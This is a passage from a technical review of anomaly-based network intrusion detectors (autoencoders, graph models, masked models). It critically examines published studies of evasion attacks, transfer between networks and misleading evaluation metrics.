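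The attacker in this experiment had a copy of the detector and all its parameters, and lacked only the random masks that the deployed detector would draw. Because the masks are random, the deployed detector may give disguised traffic a higher score than the copy did, whereas without randomness a disguise that works on the copy also works on the deployed detector.

This is a real test against an informed attacker, but not the hardest one. Hashemi and Keller adapted the disguise from earlier work against Kitsune, which has no random masks, so their results are weaker evidence about an attacker whose method allows for the randomness from the start. Hiding features also can't help detect the theft of customer records in the backup example, because all the features there are consistent with each other.

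The masks also take computing time. The packet version handled 3,285 packets a second on a graphics processor, whereas Kitsune handled about 5,400 on a Raspberry Pi. Scoring each block of 20 packets once, instead of starting a new block at every packet, raised the packet version's speed to 65,700 packets a second with almost the same detection rate.

### Looking at where the error falls

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) keeps the errors on different features separate, as Lewandowski and Paffenroth do, and looks for signs of tampering in them. It starts from an earlier attack that gets past an autoencoder by changing only the gaps between packets. The attacker knows the type of model and its input features, and can collect normal traffic and train a substitute model on it. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested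 on UQ-IoT, a collection of traffic from household devices such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers, using port scans, service scans and ARP spoofing.

The autoencoder takes blocks of 235 packets and describes each packet with 235 bits, of which 32 record the time since the previous packet. Their error-location detector adds up the absolute errors in the 32 timing columns and divides by the total over all columns:

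share = (error in the timing columns) / (error in all columns)

If errors were spread evenly, the timing features' share would be 32/235, or about 14%. An attack that tampers only with timing tends to raise that share. On the cameras, the average share was about 4% for unaltered traffic and 32% for disguised traffic. For ARP spoofing, the gap was much narrower, at 12% and 19%. The detector raises an alarm when the share passes a fixed threshold. Because it uses proportions, it can still work when the model always reconstructs some other field badly.

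The timing-consistency detector uses only the timing bits. It has a second, small autoencoder trained on the timing of unaltered traffic, and it raises an alarm when that autoencoder's error exceeds the 99th percentile of its errors on such traffic. The score is still reconstruction error, computed on a narrower set of features, so it depends on the same assumptions that the training data is stable and representative.

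| Measure | Error location | Timing consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised blocks tested | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Disguised blocks missed | 111 | 19 |
| Recall | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Unaltered blocks flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |
| Precision | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| F1 score | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Bunzel and Siwakoti summarise every measure for both detectors as 0.99 or higher, which slightly overstates the timing detector's recall of 0.986. The pooled figures also hide a failure on one device, a smart light bulb, where the error-location detector caught only 28% of the disguised port scans and 24% of the disguised service scans. The detector missed 111 blocks in all, so these scans can account for at most about 150 of the 39,058 disguised blocks, too few to change the pooled figures much.

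There are exactly as many unaltered blocks as disguised ones, and the unaltered scores include ARP spoofing, so at least some of the unaltered blocks seem to be the original attacks. Two false alarms in 39,058 may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the detector would flag ordinary household traffic.

A larger problem is that much of the disguise was lost when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back. Packet files store time in whole microseconds and timestamps must move forward, which undid much of the tampering and returned the autoencoder's error almost to its value for the undisguised attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested the error-location detector on the in-memory version, which had never been sent over a network. They tested the timing detector on the saved files, in which the autoencoder would probably have recognised most of the attacks anyway.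 So neither experiment shows a detector catching real packets that had got past the autoencoder.

The study tested both detectors only against an attacker unaware of them, and the design relies on that attacker altering only timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that someone who changed other fields and kept the timing close to normal could get past both detectors. They leave adaptive attackers and the monitoring of other groups of features to future work. The results support only the conclusion that tampering confined to one known group of features can leave a visible trace in that group.

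### Timing disguises and frozen thresholds

In *NOS-Gate*, Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed (2026) assume an attacker who knows more about what the detector measures. Their detector is for home gateways, the boxes that connect household devices to the internet. Much household traffic is encrypted, so the detector relies on metadata such as packet sizes and timing. The attacker has taken over household devices, knows the detector's features and the length of its time window, and can change packet timing and, within limits, packet sizes. The attack must still send a minimum amount of data, keep the gaps between packets close to those of a similar normal device, and avoid noticeably delaying other traffic.

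Every quarter of a second, NOS-Gate measures how far each of a flow's 14 features is from its recent average and combines the deviations into one number. That number feeds a state that builds up while deviations continue and leaks away when they stop. A second state rises after sustained activity and pulls the first one down, so that a single event does not set off a long string of alarms. The score depends on the first state, so it can react to small, persistent deviations that remain when an attacker smooths out the obvious spikes, as can the running total of reconstruction errors described earlier.

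Bilal and colleagues set thresholds without labels, as an operator would have to. Their software treats the first 60% of each four-hour run as harmless, sets each flow's threshold at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of its scores in that period, and then freezes it. They report the false positive rate that these frozen thresholds produced. This is more realistic than choosing the threshold from the scores of the test traffic, as Mirsky and colleagues did for their 0.1% figures. However, an attacker who is active during the early period can still poison the threshold.

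The achieved rate matched the target of 0.1%, but it is not entirely clear whether that figure covers only later, held-out traffic or an attack-free run over the full four hours, since the paper describes both. If it covers the full run, and that run includes the calibration period, calibration guarantees part of the match.

At that setting, NOS-Gate missed 1 of 21 incidents. A small network that predicts the next window from the previous eight missed 3, and Kitsune's ensemble of autoencoders and a plain autoencoder each missed 5. The other three detectors all caught the incident that NOS-Gate missed, so it was not simply the hardest to detect. Because there were only 21 incidents, Bilal and colleagues treat the comparison as supporting evidence.

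In the simulated home, which has 64 flows with four windows a second each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% comes to about 920 false alarms an hour. After several alarms in quick succession on one flow, NOS-Gate temporarily gives that flow a smaller share of the connection instead of alerting an analyst. This does limited harm if the alarms are false. But the researchers use the first window above the threshold to time detection. If one such window is also enough to count an incident as detected, luck could account for some detections. A ten-minute incident has 2,400 windows, so if false alarms are independent and occur in 0.1% of windows, the chance of at least one is about 91%.

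All the traffic in the study is synthetic, generated from seven simulated homes. The disguise keeps to the limits on volume, timing and delay but doesn't aim to lower NOS-Gate's score, so the attacker uses knowledge of the features without adapting to the detector. Bilal and colleagues also did not test an attacker who spreads the activity over many short flows or several destinations to keep any single flow from building up enough evidence. They suggest that a defence might add up evidence for each device or destination.

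### Guarantees for small changes

Tests can only cover the disguises that researchers think of. A certified robustness method proves that no change below a stated size can alter the model's classification of a given input. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for traffic analysis, for changes that include lengthened packets, added delays and dummy packets.

*BARS* (2023) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the verdict that most copies receive. In the standard version with bell-curve noise, if a share p of the copies receive the same verdict, that verdict holds for any change to the input of total length up to σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.23 when p is 99% and zero when p is 50%. *BARS*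 shapes the noise to fit the boundary between verdicts, which gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods on three deep-learning systems for traffic analysis.

A certificate guarantees that small changes to the traffic won't change the detector's verdict, but the verdict may already be wrong. Mimicry can also involve large changes, such as spreading a theft over months, which may fall far outside the certified limit. The certified verdict for the customer records disguised as a nightly backup could well be "normal".

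## Does a detector that works on one network work on another?

Most of the tests so far used traffic from one place for both training and testing. Anyone who buys or downloads a detector has a different network, and three separate things may not carry over to it.

Suppose a company trains a detector on its own office traffic and sells it to a hospital. If the hospital installs it unchanged, both the model and the threshold have to suit the hospital's traffic. If the hospital keeps the model but sets a new threshold from a week of its own traffic, the model must still give attacks higher scores than normal flows. If the hospital retrains the model from scratch, only the design (the features, the type of neural network and the training procedure) has to carry over.

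A bad threshold is the easiest failure to fix, because the hospital needs only some normal traffic and a few minutes of computing to replace it. A bad model has to be retrained, and clean traffic for that is hard to find. If the design fails even after retraining, the hospital has nothing left to adjust. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it shows whether a model's ranking carries over to the new network. Recall and the false positive rate at the old threshold show whether that threshold still works. Many studies report only the F1 score, which combines errors in the ranking with errors in the threshold and also depends on the share of attacks in the test.

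### Moving a trained autoencoder to a related network

*Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, by Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, is the most direct test of reconstruction error across networks. It uses two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Moving a detector between them should be easy, because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated the normal traffic in both with the same software, which imitates behaviour learned from a group of real users. The main difference is the network, which had 14 machines in 2017 and 500 machines in Amazon's cloud in 2018.

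They removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which could identify the test network, and kept 67 features. They trained four kinds of model on 50,000 normal flows from one dataset and used labelled attacks from the same dataset to choose each model's settings and threshold. Then they tested the models, unchanged, on the other dataset. The table shows the autoencoder's results. Its last column is calculated from the published recall, precision and test set sizes.

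| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Attacks caught | Normal flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 0.978 | 98% | 16% |
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.920 | 92% | 23% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.643 | 90% | 81% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.575 | 83% | 91% |

Neither the threshold nor the ranking transferred between networks. In the last row, the detector flagged a larger share of the normal flows than of the attacks. A new threshold would cut the false alarms, but the detector would still separate attacks from normal flows poorly, because an AUC of 0.575 is not far above chance.

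Across the four models, accuracy (the share of all flows classified correctly) fell by an average of 25.63% and AUC by 30.45%, relative to each model's score on its own dataset. The drop in accuracy understates the problem. Attacks made up about 73% of both test sets, so a rule that flags every flow would be about 73% accurate, while the transferred autoencoders were 71% and 64% accurate.

A detector's ranking of flows can transfer to another network better than its threshold does. The one-class SVM trained on 2018 traffic had an AUC of 0.774 on the 2017 data, the best of any transferred model. At its old threshold it caught 99.9% of the attacks, but by the same calculation it also flagged 99.6% of the normal flows. Even with a new threshold, it would be a weak detector.

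Verkerken and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC to a different mix of attacks in the two datasets and to settings chosen for the wrong mix. The 2018 data has no port scans, which were easy to detect, and its infiltration attacks are harder to detect and far more numerous than those in the 2017 data. But the change of mix can't be the main cause for the autoencoder, because on the same 2018 test set, an autoencoder trained on 2018 traffic reached an AUC of 0.920 and one trained on 2017 traffic reached 0.643. The two differed in the normal traffic they had learned and in their settings, including the number of layers and the method of rescaling features.

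Rescaling may matter a good deal. The two autoencoders' thresholds were 11.58 and 0.0094, more than a thousandfold apart, partly because one model replaced each value with its rank among the training values and the other scaled each feature to a fixed range. Both methods depend on the training network. On a larger and busier network, a harmless flow can have values well outside the range in the training data, which alone raises its error.

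Verkerken and colleagues write that all four models still did significantly better than chance. Their later poster, *Fixing the Foundations* (2023), describes the same results as only slightly better than a random classifier, which describes the autoencoder more fairly.

### Four networks in one format

Two datasets from one institute provide limited evidence about whether detectors work across networks. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used four: UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and two that imitate networks of household and industrial devices, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT. Datasets usually have different features, so one model can't run on all of them. Layeghy and Portmann used versions converted to NetFlow, a common format for flow records, with the same 43 features in each.

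Layeghy and Portmann trained each model on one of four datasets and tested it on all four. Four of the models learned from labelled attacks. Three learned from normal traffic only, but none of these used reconstruction error. One was an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how few random splits separate it from the others, and two were versions of the one-class SVM. The F1 score fell by 56.28 percentage points on average for the models trained on attacks and by 28.33 points for the models trained on normal traffic only. Layeghy and Portmann conclude that models trained without attack labels generalise better.

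The scores behind those averages don't support that conclusion well. The table compares them with a rule that flags every flow as an attack, whose score can be calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset. All figures are average F1 scores in per cent.

| Models | Same dataset | Other datasets | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained on labelled attacks | 88.0 | 31.8 | 52 |
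| Isolation forest | 75.9 | 26.1 | 67 |
| Two one-class SVMs | 67.3 | 49.7 | 67 |

Even on the network where they had trained, the one-class SVMs scored about the same as the rule that flags everything, so their scores fell little on other networks. No group of models beat that rule on other networks.

Layeghy and Portmann also tested the two kinds of model on different mixes of traffic. They at first got very poor F1 scores from the models trained on normal traffic and attributed them to the extreme shares of attacks in BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. For these models only, they then removed flows until attacks and normal traffic were equally common. They tested the models trained on attacks with the original shares, which range from 4% attacks in UNSW-NB15 to 99.6% in BoT-IoT.

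That range accounts for some of the odd results. The Extra Trees classifier scored 94.8 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, and 4.9 the other way round. Layeghy and Portmann present this asymmetry as a finding about generalisation, but a rule that flags everything shows a similar asymmetry, scoring 99.8 on BoT-IoT and about 8 on UNSW-NB15. One neural network scored 46 on the dataset it was trained on and 92 on BoT-IoT.

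More usefully, they measured how much each feature contributed to each prediction to see what the models had learned. For Extra Trees trained on BoT-IoT, only the highest "time to live" in the flow mattered on ToN-IoT. Each router lowers this counter by one so that lost packets eventually disappear, and its starting value depends mostly on the sender's operating system. The model had learned to tell the attackers' machines from the others. A random forest and a neural network trained on the same data got exactly the same scores on all three other datasets, so they had probably learned the same rule.

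An autoencoder trained on normal traffic can't learn that rule, because it never sees the attackers' machines during training. It can still benefit from the same flaw in the data. If every normal machine in a test network has one starting value and the attackers' machines have another, the autoencoder will reconstruct the attackers' flows badly whatever they contain. The detector will then look good on that dataset but may miss the same attack when it comes from an ordinary office laptop.

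### One model trained by several networks

A more favourable result comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their traffic. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. Bertoli, Pereira Junior and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks*, trained an autoencoder this way for ten rounds, treating each of the four NetFlow datasets as one organisation.

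The autoencoder also received an extra feature from an older statistical method, the Energy Flow Classifier (EFC). It calculates a number called an energy from a flow's features and compares it with the energies of normal flows. Its verdict on each flow became one more input to the autoencoder. These are average F1 scores over the four datasets:

| Method | Training | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | One network, tested on the same one | 0.35 |
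| Autoencoder | One network, tested on the others | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder | All four, federated | 0.51 |
| EFC | One network, tested on the same one | 0.77 |
| EFC | One network, tested on the others | 0.52 |
| Autoencoder with EFC | All four, federated, threshold from normal traffic | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder with EFC | All four, federated, threshold also from labelled attacks | 0.84 |

A single autoencoder with the extra feature worked reasonably well on four quite different networks, and no organisation had to reveal its traffic. The best version had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.98 on three of the datasets and 0.76 on ToN-IoT. These scores are far better than those Verkerken and colleagues got by moving an autoencoder unchanged to another network.

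The autoencoder contributed less to this than the EFC did. The federated autoencoder alone did no better than flagging every flow, which would score about 0.52 on these four datasets. Adding the EFC raised the score to 0.77, the same as the EFC achieved alone when each network trained its own. The improvement to 0.84 came from a rule that needs labelled attacks. Each organisation calculates the average reconstruction error of its normal flows and of its attacks, then classifies a new flow by which average its error is closer to.

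All four networks took part in the training and set their own thresholds, so the experiment did not test a network that the model had never seen. It shows that organisations can share a model if each one contributes to the training and sets its own threshold. A hospital that installs the finished model without joining the training faces the situation that Verkerken and colleagues tested. The shared model's false positive rate also reached 18% on ToN-IoT, far too high for daily use.

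### Keeping the normal traffic local

These results suggest that a detector should learn normal traffic on the network where it will run. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, advise against moving trained models between networks at all, because networks vary so much. But they argue that attacks, such as floods, behave in much the same way on every network, so organisations can use each other's recordings of attacks.

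XeNIDS, the framework from Apruzzese and colleagues, always takes the normal traffic for training and testing from the same network and varies only the source of the attacks. They demonstrated it on versions of six public datasets, with a separate random forest for each kind of attack. On CTU13, whose only attacks come from botnets (machines that an attacker controls remotely), the detectors scored an F1 of 98% on their own botnets. They averaged 80% on botnet traffic from other datasets and 38% on floods. When Apruzzese and colleagues added attacks from the other networks to the training data, the scores rose to about 99%, with under 0.1% false positives.

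Apruzzese and colleagues were rightly suspicious of such high scores. In one experiment, detectors trained and tested only on attacks borrowed from other networks scored between 98.6% and 99.9%. On UNSW-NB15, the score was 99.9% for borrowed botnet traffic but 83% for the network's own. The detectors may have recognised that the borrowed flows came from another network. For one botnet, they compared the features that mattered to detectors on its original network with those that mattered elsewhere. Most of the features differed, so the researchers could not rule this explanation out.

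Inserting a recorded attack into local traffic can be a misleading test of whether an autoencoder would detect that attack. Any flow from a different network may have a high reconstruction error, so a high score would not prove that the detector had responded to anything malicious. A fair test would also insert harmless flows from the network where the attack was recorded and check that they score lower.

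Traffic from another network can look unusual partly because of the software that records it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a flow record as the product of what the machines did, the network they did it on, and the program that turned the packets into records. Two programs can end a flow at different points or record its duration in different units. One published version of UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million flows and another has 1.6 million, although both describe the same traffic. Replacing this program may therefore raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error even if the network hasn't changed.

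Borrowed attacks are of limited use to an autoencoder because it trains only on normal traffic. The most encouraging recent evidence on transfer, from Verkerken's *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), is of limited use for the same reason. After several failed attempts to transfer models between public datasets, Verkerken concluded that the main problem was data quality, not model design. He built a tool that generates and labels attack traffic in small isolated environments. Models trained with this traffic transferred to public datasets and to a real network, provided that he had configured the simulated network to resemble the target.

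The tool generates only malicious traffic, so it can train a classifier to recognize attacks on a given network, but not an autoencoder, which has to learn what is normal there. Its labelled attacks fit the local network and could still help someone who runs an autoencoder choose among trained models or set a threshold. The studies of random seeds and compressed layers found that normal traffic alone is a poor guide to those choices.

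### The same design on five datasets

If operators have to train a detector on their own network, its design has to work on networks other than the one it was developed on. Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, tried to run published detectors as a user would, with the default settings, on datasets that the detectors' creators had mostly not used. Of 15 systems, they excluded 11, nine of them because the code was missing, crashed or ran out of memory.

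The four that remained were Kitsune, a successor to it named HELAD, a supervised neural network with three layers, and Slips, a public tool that looks for malicious behaviour. Slips did worst, with an average F1 score of 0.13. These are the results for the other three:

| Dataset | Kitsune: recall | Kitsune: precision | Kitsune: F1 | HELAD: F1 | Supervised network: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere (household devices) | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.349 |
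| Mirai (Kitsune's own recording) | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.951 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.861 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.783 | 0.988 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.214 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.991 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.975 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.536 | 0.990 |

Kitsune did well on the three datasets of connected devices and failed on the two that imitate general computer networks. On CIC-IDS2017 it caught nearly all the attacks, but only about one alarm in 90 was real. Calculating from the published figures, it flagged about 45% of the normal traffic. On UNSW-NB15 it flagged about 29% of the normal traffic and only 21% of the attacks, which is worse than flagging packets at random.

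The pattern makes sense for a method that learns regularities, because a camera or a smart plug repeats a few simple exchanges, while people at office computers do new things all the time. Hesford and colleagues suggest that Kitsune may be fitted too closely to device datasets, and that some datasets lacked a clean stretch of normal traffic for it to learn from.

Their procedure may have worsened Kitsune's results. When a dataset was too large, they tested on a random sample of its packets, sorted by time. Sampling widens the gaps between packets and lowers the packet rates, and Kitsune's features consist largely of such statistics. Still, Kitsune's failure on CIC-IDS2017 is consistent with Hashemi and Keller's separate test, in which it also did badly on that dataset.

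Hesford and colleagues gave every system an advantage by choosing its thresholds from the test results. They picked the value that caught the most attacks with a tolerable number of false alarms, so the scores don't show whether a threshold chosen on one network would work on another. Kitsune's precision of 0.011 on CIC-IDS2017 suggests that no threshold kept false alarms tolerable there, or that the search missed one that did.

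### The winner that flagged everything

Hesford and colleagues call the supervised network the most versatile system because it had the highest average F1 score, 0.854. But its other scores show that it labelled all traffic as attacks. On every dataset, its recall was exactly 1 and its accuracy equalled its precision (0.9820 on UNSW-NB15, for example).

Suppose a test has A attacks and N normal flows, and the detector catches every attack and correctly passes k of the normal flows. Its alarms then consist of A attacks and N − k normal flows, so

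precision = A / (A + N − k)

accuracy = (A + k) / (A + N)

The two are equal only if k is 0 or N. If k were N, the detector would have made no mistakes and both would be 1. Both were below 1 on all five datasets, so k was 0 and the detector flagged every flow.

A detector that flags everything is useless to an operator, but it scores well when nearly all the traffic is attacks. The network's precision on UNSW-NB15 implies that 98% of its test set was attacks, although attacks make up only about 4% of the flows in the NetFlow version of that dataset. The system's code may instead have treated normal traffic as the class to detect, in which case the network raised no alarms, which is also useless.

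The three systems were evidently tested on different data even when the dataset had the same name. The published figures imply that attacks made up about 0.5% of Kitsune's test on CIC-IDS2017, 56% of HELAD's and 98% of the supervised network's. A ranking by F1 score across these tests reflects the share of attacks as much as the quality of the detectors. On the Mirai recording, where about nine packets in ten belong to the attack, the network that flagged everything had an F1 score of 0.951, higher than both Kitsune's and HELAD's.

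### How much a score on one network proves

A detector that scores well on one dataset can separate that dataset's attacks from its normal traffic. It may do this without recognising anything malicious, depending on how the dataset was made.

Most public datasets contain simulated traffic, because real traffic contains private information that is hard to remove. UNSW-NB15 comes from a traffic generator and BoT-IoT from simulated services on virtual machines. According to Hesford and colleagues, a group that included Layeghy and Portmann compared the normal traffic in CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT with traffic from two real networks. The statistics differed significantly, and the group concluded that success on simulated data does not guarantee success on a real network. This matters more for reconstruction error than for an attack classifier, because the autoencoder has learned only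 simulated normal traffic. If that traffic is more regular than real traffic, the autoencoder will reconstruct the test traffic too easily, and the false positive rate will be lower than it would be on a real network.

Labels can also be wrong. Bertoli and colleagues' detector made 5,949 mistakes in 200,000 flows from UNSW-NB15, and 99% were false alarms. Most of these came from a range of addresses that, according to the dataset's documentation, should have sent only attacks. If those flows were attacks, the detector was right, the labels were wrong, and the reported precision of 0.57 on that dataset is too low. On ToN-IoT, 71% of the mistakes were missed scans, most from three machines. Bertoli and colleagues wonder whether some of these scans came from a tool that administrators also use to check their own systems for weaknesses, which would make them hard to tell from legitimate use.

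The usual way of splitting a dataset makes the test even easier. In the experiments by Verkerken and colleagues, the normal flows from CIC-IDS2017 all came from Monday, the day without attacks, and were split at random between training and testing. The autoencoder that reached 0.978 therefore never had to score a normal flow from another day. Any difference between Monday and the rest of the week would have helped it separate normal flows from attacks, even if the difference had nothing to do with the attacks. A test that included normal flows from Tuesday to Friday would be harder and closer to what an operator faces.

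Verkerken's thesis lists further weaknesses that other researchers have found in these datasets, including too little variety, features that reveal the label, and labels whose basis is unclear. He and his colleagues had removed addresses and ports, the most obvious such features, but their autoencoders still failed on the other dataset. The time-to-live rule shows that less obvious ones remain.

A simple safeguard is to run a trivial rule on the same data, as Arp and colleagues did with a packet count on the Mirai recording. A rule that flags everything is even easier to evaluate, since its scores can be calculated from only the share of attacks in the test set. Comparing against that rule would have exposed the weakness of the supervised network in the comparison by Hesford and colleagues. It would also have shown that Layeghy and Portmann's one-class SVMs had hardly learned anything even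 before they were tested on another network.

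## Do masked and graph-based models avoid these failures?

A plain autoencoder scores each flow separately and is trained without anything resembling an attack. Newer self-supervised detectors are designed to change one of these conditions. Some reconstruct a flow together with its surroundings, so that other traffic from the machines involved affects the score. Others train a neural network on normal traffic but score a flow by how far its internal representation is from those of normal flows, instead of by reconstruction error. Several of these detectors beat older ones on public datasets, but few researchers have tested them on drifting traffic, disguised attacks or a computer network other than the one used for training.

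### How GraphIDS works

*Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) introduces GraphIDS, which still uses reconstruction error but changes what the model reconstructs.

The software first represents the traffic as a graph in which each machine is a point and each flow is an arrow from sender to receiver, labelled with features such as packet and byte counts. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring parts of a graph, then turns each flow into a vector of 64 to 96 numbers. Because the vector also depends on the flow's neighbours in the graph, two flows with identical features can get different vectors if one of the senders is also flooding a server.

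GraphIDS then shuffles the vectors, splits them into groups of up to 512, and compresses each vector to 32 or 48 numbers. A transformer, a type of network, reconstructs each vector using information from the rest of its group through a mechanism called attention. This lets it learn which kinds of flow tend to occur together.

During training, GraphIDS randomly masks 15% of the attention between flows so that the reconstruction can't rely too heavily on a few flows. It removes the mask when it scores new traffic. The mask hides none of the input, unlike Hashemi and Keller's defence, which erases features during scoring as well.

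For a flow with vector h and reconstruction ĥ, the anomaly score is the squared error over all k numbers in the vector:

score = (h₁ − ĥ₁)² + (h₂ − ĥ₂)² + … + (hₖ − ĥₖ)²

The two networks train together to make this error small for normal flows. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the flow's fixed features, but in GraphIDS the graph network produces the target, so training could in principle lower the error by giving every flow nearly the same vector. Attacks would then reconstruct as well as normal flows. The training objective has no term that prevents this collapse. The published runs avoided it, and labelled attacks may have helped, because the researchers used them in a validation set to keep the version of each model that ranked attacks best. That would have ruled out a collapsed model, but an operator without labelled attacks would lack this check.

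A model that looks at a flow's neighbours can still fail to notice that there are unusually many of them. The tuned versions of GraphIDS average the features of neighbouring flows, and the average of forty ordinary connections looks much like one ordinary connection. The laptop in the earlier example, which contacted forty file servers in ten minutes, might therefore not stand out.

### GraphIDS on public datasets

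The researchers tested GraphIDS on two NetFlow versions each of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Version 3 adds ten timing features to the 43 in version 2. The main measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of attacks in the data, here 0.04 to 0.13.

| Model | UNSW-NB15 v2 | UNSW-NB15 v3 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 v2 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 v3 |
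|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphIDS | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.882 |
| Graph network with a plain autoencoder | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.846 |
| Transformer without the graph network | 0.600 | 0.991 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| Anomal-E | 0.749 | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.256 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.284 | 0.438 | 0.591 | 0.120 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the graph. Without it, the transformer did much worse on three of the four datasets. Replacing the transformer with a plain autoencoder changed the scores by less than they varied between random seeds. Masking mattered even less, raising the PR-AUC from 0.866 to 0.877 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 v3 and changing it by about 0.002 or less on the other datasets.

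Anomal-E, an earlier detector, trains a graph network and then passes its vectors to a conventional anomaly detector. Its public code used attack labels to prepare the data and chose the anomaly detector that scored best on the test set. The GraphIDS researchers removed both advantages before the comparison.

GraphIDS mostly missed infiltration attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because these attacks closely resemble normal traffic. The features themselves limit how well any detector can catch attacks of this kind.

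The researchers split each dataset at random, so the test flows came from the same days and the same machines as the training flows. They trained a separate model for each dataset and used labelled attacks to choose settings and thresholds. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about later traffic, disguised attacks or other networks. The researchers acknowledge that abrupt shifts may cause more false alarms or missed attacks.

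GraphIDS also ignores the time of each flow, because including timestamps lowered its PR-AUC on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 v3 from 0.852 to 0.791. *Timestamp-Aware Spatio-Temporal Graph Contrastive Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) instead presents a detector that builds a series of graphs in time order. It outperformed other self-supervised detectors on four datasets. Using time as an input can help a model recognise sequences, but this does not show how the model performs when normal traffic changes.

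### Graph detectors on later traffic

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) compares five graph detectors, including Anomal-E but not GraphIDS, on four datasets. Zhao and Hassan trained the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic from the same recording. They also built a simple control, GIDS-Lite, which has no neural network.

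GIDS-Lite describes each connection with 296 numbers. These cover how each machine usually connects to others, how often the two machines have been in contact and how long ago the last contact was. It applies principal component analysis with 12 directions and uses the reconstruction error as the score. This is essentially the 2004 method with a different input.

| Dataset | GIDS-Lite: PR-AUC | Best graph detector: PR-AUC | GIDS-Lite: recall at 1% false positives | GIDS-Lite: recall at 0.1% false positives |
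|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | 0.980 | 0.808 | 94% | under 4% |
| OpTC (simulated company) | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0% | under 4% |
| LANL (Los Alamos National Laboratory) | 0.510 | 0.620 | 62% | 34% |
| Campus (large network gateway) | 0.322 | 0.915 | 9% | under 4% |

No design won on every dataset. GIDS-Lite came first on two, but its win on OpTC means little because attacks make up 97.6% of the test data, so even a random ranking would score about 0.976. On the Campus data, the graph detector Pikachu was far ahead, and Anomal-E flagged every connection. In the GraphIDS experiments, principal component analysis did badly on ordinary flow features, so the choice of what to reconstruct may matter more than the model that reconstructs it.

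The graph detectors also had the threshold problem. Two of them, including Euler, set the threshold from a random sample of the training data. Across ten samples, Euler's recall varied by 70 percentage points on the Campus data. Pikachu's published method chooses the threshold from the labelled test data. When Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold in advance, the share of attack campaigns that Pikachu detected at LANL fell from 59.6% to zero.

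They also tested an attacker who knows a detector's internals and can add harmless-looking connections from a machine under their control. The three graph detectors tested had caught at least one attack in eight combinations of detector and dataset. In six of the eight, adding a few connections hid every attack the detector had caught. In one of the other two, no attack escaped detection. These results are an upper limit on how easy evasion is, because an attacker without that knowledge would need a substitute model.

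GIDS-Lite has no graph network to attack, but an attacker who could change its input features also evaded it, most easily on the two datasets where it had scored best.

### Scoring the compressed version instead

*CITADEL* (Li, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) trains a masked autoencoder but does not use its reconstruction error to detect attacks. It arranges 31 selected features in an 8 × 8 grid, with related features close together. During training, 75% of the grid is hidden and the network learns to fill it in.

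After training, the detector keeps only the encoder, which compresses the input. Local Outlier Factor then checks whether a flow's compressed version lies in a sparser area than its nearest neighbours do. Like DAGMM, this can catch an attack that the autoencoder would have reconstructed perfectly, but it can't catch one whose compressed version lies among those of normal flows.

CITADEL also updates itself. It keeps 5,000 samples in memory and tests whether new data differs from them. If it does, CITADEL replaces up to 1,000 of the samples to make the memory resemble the new data. Li and colleagues train on normal data only, but no one checks which new flows are normal during an update, so on a live network an attack in the new data could enter the memory.

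The drift in their experiments is artificial. For each of six datasets, they divided the normal traffic into five clusters of similar flows, did the same with the attacks, and paired each normal cluster with a nearby attack cluster. They then presented the pairs to the detector one after another. Real drift seldom replaces one kind of traffic completely with another, and the order of the clusters here is unrelated to time.

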